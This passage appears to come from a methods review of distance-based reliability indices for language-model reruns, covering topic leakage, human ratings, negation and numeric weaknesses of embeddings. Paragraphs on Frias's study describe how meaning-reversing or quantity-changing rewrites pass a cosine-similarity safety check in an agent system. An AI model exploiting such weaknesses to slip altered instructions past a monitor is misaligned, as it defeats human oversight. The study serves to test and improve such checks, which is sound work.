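A fixed denominator would remove the dependence on the spread of the prompts. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models (2026)* reports the ICC and a consistency measure that divides each task's variance by 0.25, the largest possible variance of a right/wrong result. Applying this to the GAIA Level 3 figures and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for GPT-5, which reverses the order of their ICCs. Embeddings have no equally useful maximum. The squared distance between two vectors of length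 1 can reach 4, but only if they point in opposite directions, so 4 is a poor benchmark for ordinary answers. When several models answer the same prompts, a researcher could divide every model's within-prompt distance by one shared number, such as the average between-prompt distance across all the models. The models' order would then depend only on how similar each model's answers to the same prompt are.

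### What to report with the index

A study should report both $\mathrm{MSD}_w$ and $\mathrm{MSD}_b$, because readers cannot tell from the index alone which of them made two results differ. With a Hilbert distance, readers can also use them to estimate the index for their own prompts. In the support example, $\mathrm{MSD}_b - \mathrm{MSD}_w$, which does not depend on rerun noise, is 0.8 for the varied questions and 0.05 for the password questions. A reader who had only the results for the varied questions could take their $\mathrm{MSD}_w$ of 0.2 and, after estimating 0.05 for the password questions, correctly predict an index of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.2), or 0.20.

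This prediction assumes that the within-prompt distance is the same for both sets, which is often untrue. On GAIA, two GPT-5 runs got different marks on 11% of Level 1 questions and 19% of Level 3 questions. A study with several kinds of prompt should therefore report the within-prompt distance for each kind, and preferably for each prompt, which would also reveal the concentrated variation that Sediqin and colleagues found.

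The study should also report where its prompts came from, which subjects they cover, whether some are near-copies of others, and which ones the researchers dropped. Milletarì and Kundu write that "more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix". Comparisons between models should use the same prompts, but even then the between-prompt distance can differ from model to model, as it does on GAIA Level 3.

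Finally, researchers should state whether they investigated agreement or reliability. Medical researchers already have guidelines that require this in the title or abstract, as the first item, according to *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*. A high dbICC is a measure of reliability, but if a paper calls a model "consistent" because of it, readers will probably assume agreement.

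## Rerun studies with free text: similarity inside a prompt and between prompts

Several studies have rerun language models and compared the answers themselves instead of scores. Most report the average cosine similarity between reruns of the same prompt, $\bar c_w$. The dbICC also needs the average similarity between answers to different prompts, $\bar c_b$, which few of these studies report.

### Repeatability and accuracy in medical diagnosis

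Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, took two terms from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is the agreement between measurements under the same conditions, which for a language model means reruns of one prompt. Reproducibility is the agreement under different conditions chosen in advance, which here means several prompts that ask for the same thing in different ways.

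The repeatability score is the average cosine over all pairs of reruns, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde S = \frac{\bar c_w + 1}{2}$$

The rescaling raises every value below 1. Two texts with a cosine of 0 get a score of 0.5, so scores almost never fall in the lower half of the scale. The framework also includes a score based on the model's token probabilities, which is high when one token is much more probable than the others at each step.

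Shyr and colleagues tested three models on 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 90 real cases of rare disease. They used five prompts, each for a different style of reasoning, such as working step by step or updating a prior belief with evidence. They ran each combination 100 times, which produced 912,000 answers.

Physicians in an earlier study had judged which of ChatGPT-4's diagnoses on the exam questions were correct. With four of the five prompts, repeatability did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect cases. The exception was a prompt for intuitive reasoning, where the score based on token probabilities was higher for correct cases. Shyr and colleagues conclude that producing a correct answer is not the same as producing it consistently.

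That conclusion is sound, but the test would probably have missed a moderate link between the two. The physicians judged answers from the earlier study, not the 100 reruns, so a question that the model gets right 60% of the time counts only as correct or incorrect. The answers are also long chains of reasoning about one patient. Two answers can share the symptoms, the test results and most of the argument but end in different diagnoses, so their cosine similarity may barely reflect the difference in diagnosis that determines accuracy.

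Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, had the highest reproducibility of meaning. Shyr and colleagues suggest that small models may overfit less to the details of a prompt. Alternatively, the model may write similar text about every patient. The average cosine similarity between answers about different patients would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Why rewordings looked more consistent than reruns

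Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, applied the framework to 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu from Reddit discussions, such as whether the virus can pass from mother to infant through breastfeeding. Each model answered the original and five rewordings of every question 30 times each, for 2,700 answers per model and 5,400 in total. The rewordings prompted the models to use the same five styles of reasoning that Shyr and colleagues used.

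The first two rows of the table give the published scores, and the other rows are calculated here from them.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability (rescaled) | 0.932 | 0.968 |
| Reproducibility (rescaled) | 0.962 | 0.966 |
| Repeatability as a raw cosine | 0.864 | 0.936 |
| Reproducibility as a raw cosine | 0.924 | 0.932 |
| Estimated cosine between single answers to different rewordings | 0.80 | 0.87 |

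The way the framework calculates reproducibility makes GPT-5 appear more consistent when the question changes than when it stays the same. This pattern held for 13 of the 15 questions (p = 0.0003).

The framework averages the 30 embeddings for each rewording into one vector, the centroid, and then compares the five centroids. Averaging removes most of the rerun noise, as in the Spearman-Brown formula, whereas repeatability compares single answers with all their noise.

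The effect of averaging can be undone approximately. If $m$ embeddings of length 1 have an average cosine of $\bar c_w$ with each other, the squared length of their centroid $\bar e$ is

$$\lVert \bar e \rVert^2 = \frac{1 + (m-1)\,\bar c_w}{m}$$

When two centroids have the same length, the cosine between them equals the average cosine between single answers divided by their squared length. The study does not report the spread of the reruns for each rewording, so the calculation assumes that it equals the spread for the original question. With $m = 30$ and $\bar c_w = 0.864$, the squared length is 0.869. The average cosine between single answers to different rewordings is then 0.924 × 0.869, or about 0.80. This is below the 0.864 for reruns, whereas the cosine between centroids, 0.924, was above it. For Gemini, whose published scores were almost equal, the average cosine between single answers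 is 0.936 for reruns and 0.87 for rewordings.

If rewording the question had no effect on GPT-5's answers, its centroids would have a cosine of 0.864/0.869, or 0.995. On the rescaled measure, its reproducibility would be 0.997 and its repeatability would still be 0.932. A reproducibility score above the repeatability score is therefore not evidence that rewording the question makes the answers more alike.

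The reversal can hold even if the spreads are not exactly equal. GPT-5's published order would hold only if reruns of the reworded questions had an average cosine above 0.93, compared with 0.864 for the original questions. Even then, answers to different rewordings would not be more alike than reruns of the same rewording, because the energy-distance argument from the section on distances rules that out for embeddings of length 1, apart from sampling error.

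Dalla Pria and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may systematically raise the scores, and they warn against comparing the averaged scores with reproducibility scores from pairwise methods. The same warning applies to their own comparison with repeatability, which is a pairwise score. Users each get one answer, so the estimates for single answers are more relevant to them.

### The missing baseline

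Dalla Pria and colleagues conclude that both chatbots are semantically stable sources on H5N1. The study does not report how similar the answers to different questions are, so readers cannot tell whether a cosine of 0.864 is high. The baselines in this table are hypothetical.

| Cosine between answers to different questions | dbICC, GPT-5 | dbICC, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
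| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The true baseline is probably not near the top of the table, because all 15 questions are about the same virus and some overlap closely. One asks why reported human cases have declined, and another asks whether reduced testing could explain the decline. Two more are about protecting cats.

The two models may also have different baselines. If the baseline were 0.5 for GPT-5 and 0.8 for Gemini, GPT-5 would have the higher index, 0.73 compared with 0.68.

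Computing the baseline would have taken the researchers almost no extra work, since they already had the embeddings. With 15 questions and 30 answers to each, there are 94,500 pairs of answers to different questions per model, and a computer can average their cosines in seconds. Other researchers cannot easily do this, because the providers' terms restrict publication of the raw answers and anyone who wants them must ask for access.

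### Forms, chats and exercise plans

Other rerun studies differ widely in design, and most also lack a baseline. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 fill in a 44-question form about a single research paper eight times. The average cosine similarity between reruns was 0.664, but it varied with the type of question. It was 0.921 for the only factual question, which asked for the publication reference, 0.750 for descriptive questions, and 0.551 for questions that asked the model to explain a decision.

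Siebers and Frantz treat cosine similarity only as "a coarse indicator of topical overlap". Since every question is about the same paper, answers to different questions probably have much in common too. If the average cosine between them were 0.5, the index would be 0.33. The eight runs are independent of each other, but the answers within a run are not, because the model answered all 44 questions in one conversation and an early answer could influence later ones.

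Hao (2026), in *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs*, used 61 chat messages from pairs of people who were solving science problems together. Four OpenAI models each wrote 100 replies to every message, once with the earlier conversation and once without it. The average cosine similarity within a model ranged from 0.715 to 0.795. These values are lower than those for bird flu, but Hao used a different embedding model and a very different kind of text, so they don't show that the models were less consistent.

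Hao also compared replies to different messages, as the dbICC requires. Without the earlier conversation, more similar messages got more similar replies, and this relationship was generally weaker when the conversation was included. Hao presents these results as curves instead of an overall average, so readers cannot calculate the dbICC from them.

In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), Lee asked three models to write exercise plans for six imaginary people, 20 times each at temperature 0.

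| Model | Average cosine between reruns | Different texts among 120 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.955 | 120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.950 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.903 | 84 |

Lee argues that Gemini's high score comes from repeated text and not from consistent reasoning. For a patient, however, identical plans are as consistent as plans can be. A bigger problem is that the same average can describe very different behaviour. For a woman with knee osteoarthritis and a history of falling, GPT-4.1 and Gemini both had an average cosine similarity of 0.984. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 slightly different plans, while Gemini produced only two different texts. Gemini's standard deviation of 0.048 implies that 19 of its 20 plans were identical and the other had a cosine of about 0.84 to them. The dbICC would not distinguish the two cases either, because it reduces the distances within prompts to their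 average.

Lee's significance tests use the 1,140 pairs of answers per model as the sample size, but those pairs come from only six scenarios, so the very small p-values are weak evidence about other patients.

An earlier study by Lee, *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same six scenarios at temperature 1. The average cosine similarity for each scenario was between 0.879 and 0.939. The lowest average was for a man who wanted to build muscle, where 14 of the 20 plans set a moderate intensity for resistance training and 6 set a high one. Most of each plan stayed the same, but someone following it would need to know the intensity.

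### Topic leakage

A few studies include a between-prompt baseline. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected 30 answers from each of 18 models to 279 open-ended questions from real users. They compared the answers with 25 measures, four of which appear below. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure how much wording two texts share, and sentence matching pairs the sentences of two answers by their embeddings. Each distance is 1 minus the similarity. The last column gives an approximate dbICC, calculated for this report by treating these distances as squared distances.

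| Measure | Same model, same prompt | Different models, same prompt | Random pair | Approximate dbICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.89 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.19 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.16 |

Every row uses the same answers, so the choice of measure alone moves the index from 0.16 to 0.89. The random pairs mix answers from different models, while the dbICC for a single model would use only that model's answers. For embeddings this should hardly matter, because Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to different prompts had a typical cosine of 0.111 when they came from one model and 0.109 when they came from two.

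If we replace one of the two reruns with an answer from a different model, the index falls only from 0.89 to 0.80 (1 − 0.176/0.895). Most of the 0.89, which would normally count as excellent, therefore has little to do with how consistent any one model is.

The main cause is topic leakage, which occurs when an answer repeats the subject of its prompt and the embedding encodes that subject. In the data of Schaeffer and colleagues, one prompt is a request for a short introduction to an invented religion, and another is a question about what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Answers to these two prompts are far apart whatever they conclude. This makes $\mathrm{MSD}_b$ large, so the index can be high even when reruns of each prompt disagree.

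Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the size of this effect while checking a study by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang and colleagues had reported that reruns of open-ended prompts usually have an average cosine similarity above 0.8, while random pairs of answers fall between 0.1 and 0.2. They describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline". Schaeffer and colleagues took answers from 43 of the models in that study and looked for pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

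They used two methods to find pairs of answers to the same prompt that contained different ideas. When they clustered the embeddings, the median cosine between such answers was 0.723. Because this method uses the same embeddings to find the pairs and to measure them, they also had Claude Fable 5 label the idea in each answer from the text alone, which gave a median of 0.703. Answers to different prompts had a median cosine of only about 0.11.

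These figures give a rough idea of how much of the index comes from the topic. A model that produced a new idea on every rerun would have a $\bar c_w$ of about 0.7 and, with a baseline of 0.11, an index of 0.67 to 0.69. When Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write metaphors, the average cosine between a model's own reruns was 0.805, which gives an index of 0.78. The difference between a new idea every time and the observed repetition is therefore only about a tenth of the scale. The exact values are uncertain because the calculation mixes medians with a mean and combines different sets of prompts, but the gap between 0.11 and 0.7 is too large for this to change the conclusion.

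Human answers would be another useful baseline, since people also repeat themselves and each other. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some through crowdsourcing, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Matched-prompt controls

One remedy is to replace the random pairs with answers to different prompts on similar subjects. Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, did this for 51,240 stories that five models wrote from 10,248 prompts. For each prompt, Payam used embeddings to find the most similar other prompts in the collection, and then calculated

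$$\text{RCI} = \frac{D_{\text{matched}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{matched}}}$$

The residual convergence index (RCI) equals $1 - D_{\text{same}}/D_{\text{matched}}$, where $D_{\text{same}}$ is the average distance between stories from the same prompt and $D_{\text{matched}}$ is the average distance between stories from matched prompts. It has the same form as the dbICC, but it does not square the distances, and it compares stories from different models because each model wrote only one story per prompt. The distances come from 213 features of the plot and narration, such as who tells the story and whether it has a single climax. Unlike distances between text embeddings, they do not directly shrink when two stories share vocabulary.

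With the three most similar prompts as controls, the index was 0.406. Payam then used only the closest prompt and set a minimum for its similarity to the original.

| Minimum similarity of the matched prompt | Prompts left | RCI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,248 | 0.397 |
| 0.65 | 6,048 | 0.389 |
| 0.70 | 2,223 | 0.352 |
| 0.75 | 690 | 0.250 |
| 0.80 | 383 | 0.174 |

The index falls by more than half as the match becomes closer. Payam warns that each row contains a different set of prompts, so the closer match may not explain the whole fall. Even the closest matches were far from equivalent. In a check of 360 pairs of prompts, only two gave nearly the same instructions for the story. How the features were coded also had a large effect. For one set of 40 prompts, the index fell from 0.380 to 0.187 after Payam reviewed and recoded the feature values.

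Controls can match questions by format instead of subject. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), a study of simulated survey responses, builds its baseline from random pairs of responses to questions of the same type and scale. This removes similarity that comes from the answer format, but not similarity that comes from the topic.

Researchers planning a rerun study can write matched prompts instead of searching for them. A good control is similar in subject and format but calls for a different answer. For the question about H5N1 and breastfeeding, one control could ask whether the virus can pass through raw cow's milk, and another whether measles can pass through breastfeeding. If answers to the original question are no closer to each other than to the control's answers, the index is near zero. Either the model gives the same answer to both questions or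 the embedding doesn't separate their answers, and reading a few of them would show which.

Controls can also be matched too closely. If the control is a rewording of the same question, a consistent model should have a low index, because its answers should not depend on the wording. For the bird flu study, the estimates for single answers give an index of about 0.31 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Gemini. The difference between $\bar c_w$ and $\bar c_b$ is 0.06 for both, so rewording shifts their answers by about the same amount. Gemini's index is higher only because its reruns vary less.

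The index therefore still depends on the prompts even with matched controls. A study could report $\bar c_w$ once and $\bar c_b$ for both random and matched prompts to show how much of the index depends on the topic.

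## Human ratings and stress tests: where embedding distances misjudge agreement

Topic leakage inflates the distance between prompts. The distance within a prompt can also mislead, because two reruns can disagree despite having almost the same embedding, or agree despite having quite different ones. One way to check is to ask people to rate how similar the reruns are and compare their ratings with the distances.

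### How readers rate reruns

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, collected 14,880 such ratings from 2,976 people. Their 100 prompts were 50 questions about short stories from the CoQA dataset and 50 real user requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. One of three small open models answered each prompt ten times, which gives 45 pairs of answers per prompt. Raters scored pairs from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). At least five people rated each pair, and the researchers averaged their scores after dropping the highest and lowest.

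The table shows the rank correlation between these ratings and four automatic measures. BERTScore uses embeddings of words in context to match each word in one text with the most similar word in the other. The last column gives results for the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model from 2018.

| Model | Prompts | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | Sentence embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | CoQA | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
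| Gemma | LMSYS | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama | CoQA | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama | LMSYS | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral | CoQA | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | LMSYS | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All | Both | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Overall, the sentence embedding did barely better than BLEU, which only counts shared sequences of words. On real user requests, the embedding's correlation with the ratings was between 0.51 and 0.70.

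The high values for Gemma and Llama on CoQA may be partly due to repetition. Nearly half of the pairs from these two models were duplicates, compared with 11% for Mistral. Any measure and nearly all raters give two identical answers the maximum score, so including such pairs raises the correlations.

Wu and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, which groups answers that imply each other. It applies to a set of answers rather than a pair, so they compared each answer with the other nine to the same prompt. The sentence embedding reached a correlation of 0.80 in this test, higher than semantic entropy. A combination of 16 scores based on the model's own token probabilities did about as well as the embedding and needs only one answer per prompt, but the researchers first had to fit it to human ratings.

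The embedding can overestimate or underestimate consistency on individual prompts. For "Write a recipe for a unique dessert", raters gave Mistral's answers a consistency of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the embedding gave 0.63. The ten answers describe different desserts but share a topic, so this is probably topic leakage again. For a request to write about introversion, raters gave Llama's answers 0.77, while the embedding gave 0.51. The dbICC rises with overestimates like the first and falls with underestimates like the second.

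The ratings are themselves imprecise. In a small test with identical answers, only 17 of 20 people gave the top score. The answers were short, averaging 53 tokens, so the results may not apply to answers several pages long.

### Meaning, form and topic

Raters asked for a single similarity score may be judging what the answers say, how they look, or both. Qiu and colleagues separated the two. Eight annotators scored 90 pairs of answers, with three annotators per pair and both answers in a pair responding to the same open-ended prompt. They first rated overall similarity, then rated meaning and form separately in a second round. Both were associated with overall similarity, with partial correlations of 0.71 for meaning (holding form constant) and 0.33 for form (holding meaning constant).

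The similarity of whole-answer embeddings had a correlation of 0.42 with rated meaning and a non-significant correlation of 0.14 with rated form. Matching the two answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model gave a correlation of 0.61 with meaning, and BLEU reached 0.54. With 90 pairs, each coefficient has a standard error of up to about 0.1, so the order is uncertain, but a single vector for the whole answer did not do better than the simpler measures. One pair of answers had a cosine similarity of 0.85, but annotators rated it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

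A more favourable result comes from Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, who studied long conversations between language models. They had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rate the similarity in meaning of 200 pairs of excerpts without seeing the embedding distances. The rank correlation between distance and rated similarity was −0.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.72 for Claude Opus 5. (Negative values are correct here, because similar texts should have small distances.)

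The choice of pairs probably matters more than the use of models rather than people as judges. Kong and colleagues drew equal numbers of pairs from each fifth of the full range of distances, and many of the excerpts came from different conversations, while Qiu and colleagues compared only answers to the same prompt. A correlation, like the ICC, is higher when the items differ more, and two topics are easier to tell apart than two answers to the same question. In Claude's ratings, topic overlap and meaning had almost the same correlation with distance (−0.73 and −0.72).

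The dbICC depends on distances between answers to different prompts and between answers to the same prompt. Embeddings do well at comparing answers on different subjects, but embedding distances correlate only moderately with human ratings when the answers are to the same question.

### Do embedding models agree with each other?

In the bird flu study, Dalla Pria and colleagues computed every consistency score with four embedding models (MiniLM, MPNet, BGE-large and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large). They used ICC(2,k) to measure how well the four agreed on the scores of the 15 questions. This coefficient gives the reliability of the four models' average score, but the study's main results use MPNet alone. The last column of the table therefore gives the reliability of a single embedding model, calculated here with the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse.

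| Answers from | Score | Average of four | Single embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Repeatability | 0.940 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | Reproducibility | 0.895 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Repeatability | 0.714 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Reproducibility | 0.876 | 0.64 |

Dalla Pria and colleagues describe the agreement of 0.714 as moderate, but the corresponding figure for a single embedding model is 0.38, which would count as poor by the usual cut-offs. Each embedding model could give a different list of the questions Gemini answers least consistently. The 0.38 figure may be low partly because Gemini's scores were all high and may have differed little across the 15 questions.

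High agreement between embedding models would not prove that their scores are correct. Developers train most embedding models in similar ways, so the models can make the same mistakes.

### Compression and shared formatting

Some embedding models give high cosines to almost any two texts. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared ten models on sentence pairs that people had rated as very dissimilar. Most models gave these pairs cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family's were between 0.6 and 1. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), four models' answers had cosines of 0.991 to 0.995 with reference summaries, although one text logically entailed the other for only 3.4% to 9.0% of the answers.

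If compression shrinks all squared distances by the same factor, the factor cancels in the dbICC. Suppose the average cosine is 0.82 between reruns and 0.10 between answers to different prompts, which gives a dbICC of 0.80. If another embedding model shrinks every squared distance to a third, the averages become 0.94 and 0.70, but the dbICC is still 0.80. This is an advantage over the average cosine between reruns, which would make the second embedding model's results look much better.

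Uneven compression changes the index. If the second embedding model shrinks only the distances between reruns, the averages are 0.94 and 0.10, and the index rises to 0.93.

Formatting shared by all answers has an effect similar to that of even compression. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave models decision problems about student life and measured how much their answers varied across repeated runs. Asking for the answers in JSON, a data format with named fields, appeared to make them more consistent. The gain disappeared when the researchers compared only the values inside the fields.

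In a simple model of this effect, each embedding is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length, one from the shared template and one from the content. Every cosine $c$ then becomes $(1+c)/2$. The averages of 0.82 and 0.10 become 0.91 and 0.55, so the reruns look more alike, but the index stays at 0.80.

Random switches between lists and paragraphs lower the index, as do the random reference numbers described in the section on distances. If a model always uses lists for recipes and never for poems, the formatting makes answers to different prompts less alike and raises the index. Both effects should be small with whole-answer embeddings, because Qiu and colleagues found that embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.14 with similarity in the use of lists and −0.02 with that of headers. Edit distance would be more sensitive to formatting changes.

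### Negation

Cao also tested whether embeddings reflect negation. He took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and used a program to write a negated version of the first sentence in each pair. The embedding models should place a sentence closer to a paraphrase than to its own negation.

The sentence was closer to its negation than to the other sentence in the pair in about 23% of pairs that people rated as very similar, and in 52% of pairs rated as roughly equivalent. The ten models included MPNet and BGE-large, which Dalla Pria and colleagues used for bird flu.

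In one of Cao's examples, the BGE-large embedding of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" has a cosine of 0.89 with that of a paraphrase and 0.94 with that of its negation. Suppose one model gives the original and the paraphrase equally often, and another gives the original and the negation equally often. If the same pattern holds for every prompt and answers to different prompts have an average cosine of 0.5, the index is 0.89 for the model that only rephrases and 0.94 for the model that contradicts itself.

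Negation can be even harder to detect from embedding distance in a longer sentence. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence of more than 40 words about research grants had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the same sentence after "not" was added. A version that differed by two words but kept the meaning had a lower similarity to the original, 0.96.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check in a working agent system. The check compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarms. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and its cosine similarity to the original was 0.9608.

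Frias traces much of the problem to word overlap. People usually reverse an instruction by changing one or two words, but restate it by replacing most of its words. In his examples, a reversal shared about 72% of its words with the original, and a faithful restatement about 6%. Across nine embedding set-ups and 20 original texts, the restatement moved the embedding further than the reversal did in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3.

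When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap, the two best embedding models gave the reversal the lower similarity in 79% to 90% of comparisons. Embeddings therefore contain some information about negation, but differences in wording can outweigh it. The test was small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and word overlap, all from one project.

Two answers to the same prompt at low temperature may share most of their words but diverge at a single point where two words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", were almost equally likely. Embedding distances tend to understate this difference. At higher temperatures, a model may give the same advice in new words, and embedding distances tend to overstate how much the answers differ.

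### A coin flip with an index of 0.97

Suppose a prompt asks whether a patient should take a drug. Over ten reruns, the model answers yes five times and no five times, in otherwise identical words. The squared distance between opposite answers is 0.04, which is 1 minus the cosine Frias measured for "withhold" and "administer". The answers to every other prompt in the set split the same way, and the mean squared distance between answers to different prompts is 0.8.

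The ten reruns form 45 pairs. The answers are opposite in 25 pairs, with a squared distance of 0.04, and identical in the other 20. The mean squared distance within prompts is 25 × 0.04/45, or 0.022, so the index is 1 − 0.022/0.8 = 0.97. This is excellent reliability by the usual cut-offs, although a patient who asks once has an even chance of either answer.

The index hardly changes with the split:

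| Yes and no answers | Pairs of reruns that disagree | dbICC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 9 and 1 | 20% | 0.99 |
| 7 and 3 | 47% | 0.98 |
| 5 and 5 | 56% | 0.97 |

The index differs by less than 0.03 between perfect agreement and a coin flip. A model that answers yes every time but rephrases its explanation, with a squared distance of 0.2 between reruns, has an index of 0.75. It therefore looks much less reliable than a model whose verdict is a coin flip, even though its own verdict is stable.

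A somewhat better embedding model would not solve the problem. Even if it increased the squared distance between opposite answers tenfold, to 0.4, the index for an even split would still be 0.72. A bootstrap interval would not show the problem either, because the within-prompt distances are the same for every prompt in this example and the interval would therefore be narrow and close to 0.97.

### Numbers and names

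Changing a single number can also change the substance of an answer. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two possible answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer names an investor with 20% and the other an investor with 5%. The question's embedding should be closer to the correct answer's, and across 13 embedding models and several number formats it was in 54% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and older types such as MPNet and MiniLM averaged 51%.

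This task requires more of the embedding than the dbICC does, because the embedding must capture whether 20% is more than 15%. For the dbICC, clearly different embeddings for the two answers would be enough. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) used short phrases such as "5 meters" to test the distances directly, checking whether phrases for similar quantities have similar embeddings.

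Averaged over 24 models, the embeddings put two comparisons in the right order 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best model reached 75%, and larger models were not clearly better. The errors follow similarity in digits rather than numerical size. For example, two widely used embedding models placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Training a simple regression to reweight the embedding coordinates improved the results only slightly, so the information does not seem to be concentrated in a few underweighted coordinates.

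If two reruns give doses of 2.5 and 7.5 milligrams, their embeddings may be closer than those of two reruns that give 2.5 and 3. This raises the index when large errors matter most. The index can also be too low. Opitz and Michail found that embeddings often match "nine" poorly with "9", and a length in metres poorly with the same length in centimetres. A model that varies only in how it writes numbers will have a lower index, even though its answers agree.

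In Frias's tests of the safety check, changed quantities were harder to detect than negations. By chance, a changed instruction would look less similar to the original than a faithful rewrite does in half of all comparisons. For changed quantities and units, this happened in only 16% of comparisons in one set of examples and 7% in another, compared with 43% and 44% for negations. Replacing "must" with "should", which weakens an instruction without reversing it, was also very hard to detect (0% and 13%).

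Changed names have received less attention in these embedding tests. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026), seven language models acted as judges, scoring the similarity of two documents identical except for one altered sentence. All seven gave the lowest scores to a negation, higher ones to a changed name, and the highest to a swap of "and" and "or". A judge that gives little weight to a changed name will overrate the consistency of a model that recommends a different hospital on each run. An embedding with the same weakness would raise the dbICC.

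### Long answers

A single contradiction lowers similarity scores less as an answer gets longer. The judges in the study by Aksoy and colleagues gave higher similarity scores when the same altered sentence appeared in a longer document. GPT-5.6 Sol gave near-maximum similarity scores to 19-sentence documents that differed by a negation in the middle.

A simplified calculation shows why embeddings can have the same problem. Suppose the embedding of an answer is the plain average of the embeddings of its $n$ sentences. If one sentence changes and its squared distance from the original is $\delta^2$, the average moves by only $\delta/n$, so the squared distance between the two answers is

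$$\frac{\delta^2}{n^2}$$

With a $\delta^2$ of 0.04 and 20 sentences, this is 0.0001. The distance between prompts does not shrink this way, because every sentence of an answer is about the topic of its prompt. The coin flip from the previous example would then have an index above 0.999.

Harmless rewording also has less effect in longer answers, but its effect shrinks more slowly. If every sentence varies independently between reruns, the variation in the average of $n$ sentences falls in proportion to $1/n$, as in the Spearman-Brown formula. A model with an index of 0.75 for single sentences would have 0.98 for answers of 20 sentences, even though its sentences were no more stable. Real embedding models do more than average sentences, so these figures are only a guide. But when two models write answers of very different lengths, length alone could produce a gap between their indices.

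Many embedding models also limit the length of their input. With default settings, the versions that Dalla Pria and colleagues used read the first 256 tokens (MiniLM), 384 (MPNet) or 512 (BGE-large) and ignore the rest. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large accepts about 8,000. In the bird flu study, the median answer to the original questions was 1,556 tokens for GPT-5 and 839 for Gemini.

Dalla Pria and colleagues report that no answers were cut off during generation, but they do not mention the embedding models' input length limits. They removed common words before computing the embeddings. Even if this halved the median Gemini answer, about 420 tokens would remain, which is over MPNet's default limit. The MPNet embeddings therefore probably left out part of many answers, though this is not certain because the token counts may include hidden reasoning.

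Leaving out the end of an answer when embedding it usually raises the index. Reruns tend to start alike and diverge later, as the Feynman answers did after 102 identical tokens, so their openings are closer together than the full texts. If the openings also restate the question, answers to different prompts stay far apart. Leaving out the end can instead lower the index when a chatbot gives its verdict in the first sentence, because a contradiction there changes the embedding of a short text more than that of a long one. Different input limits could also explain part of the disagreement between the four embedding models, since they may have processed different amounts of the same answers.

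Researchers can avoid the limit by splitting each answer into pieces and averaging their embeddings, as Kong and colleagues did with pieces of 25,000 characters. Every part of the answer then counts, but a single contradiction again has little effect on the average.

### Removing "not" before the comparison

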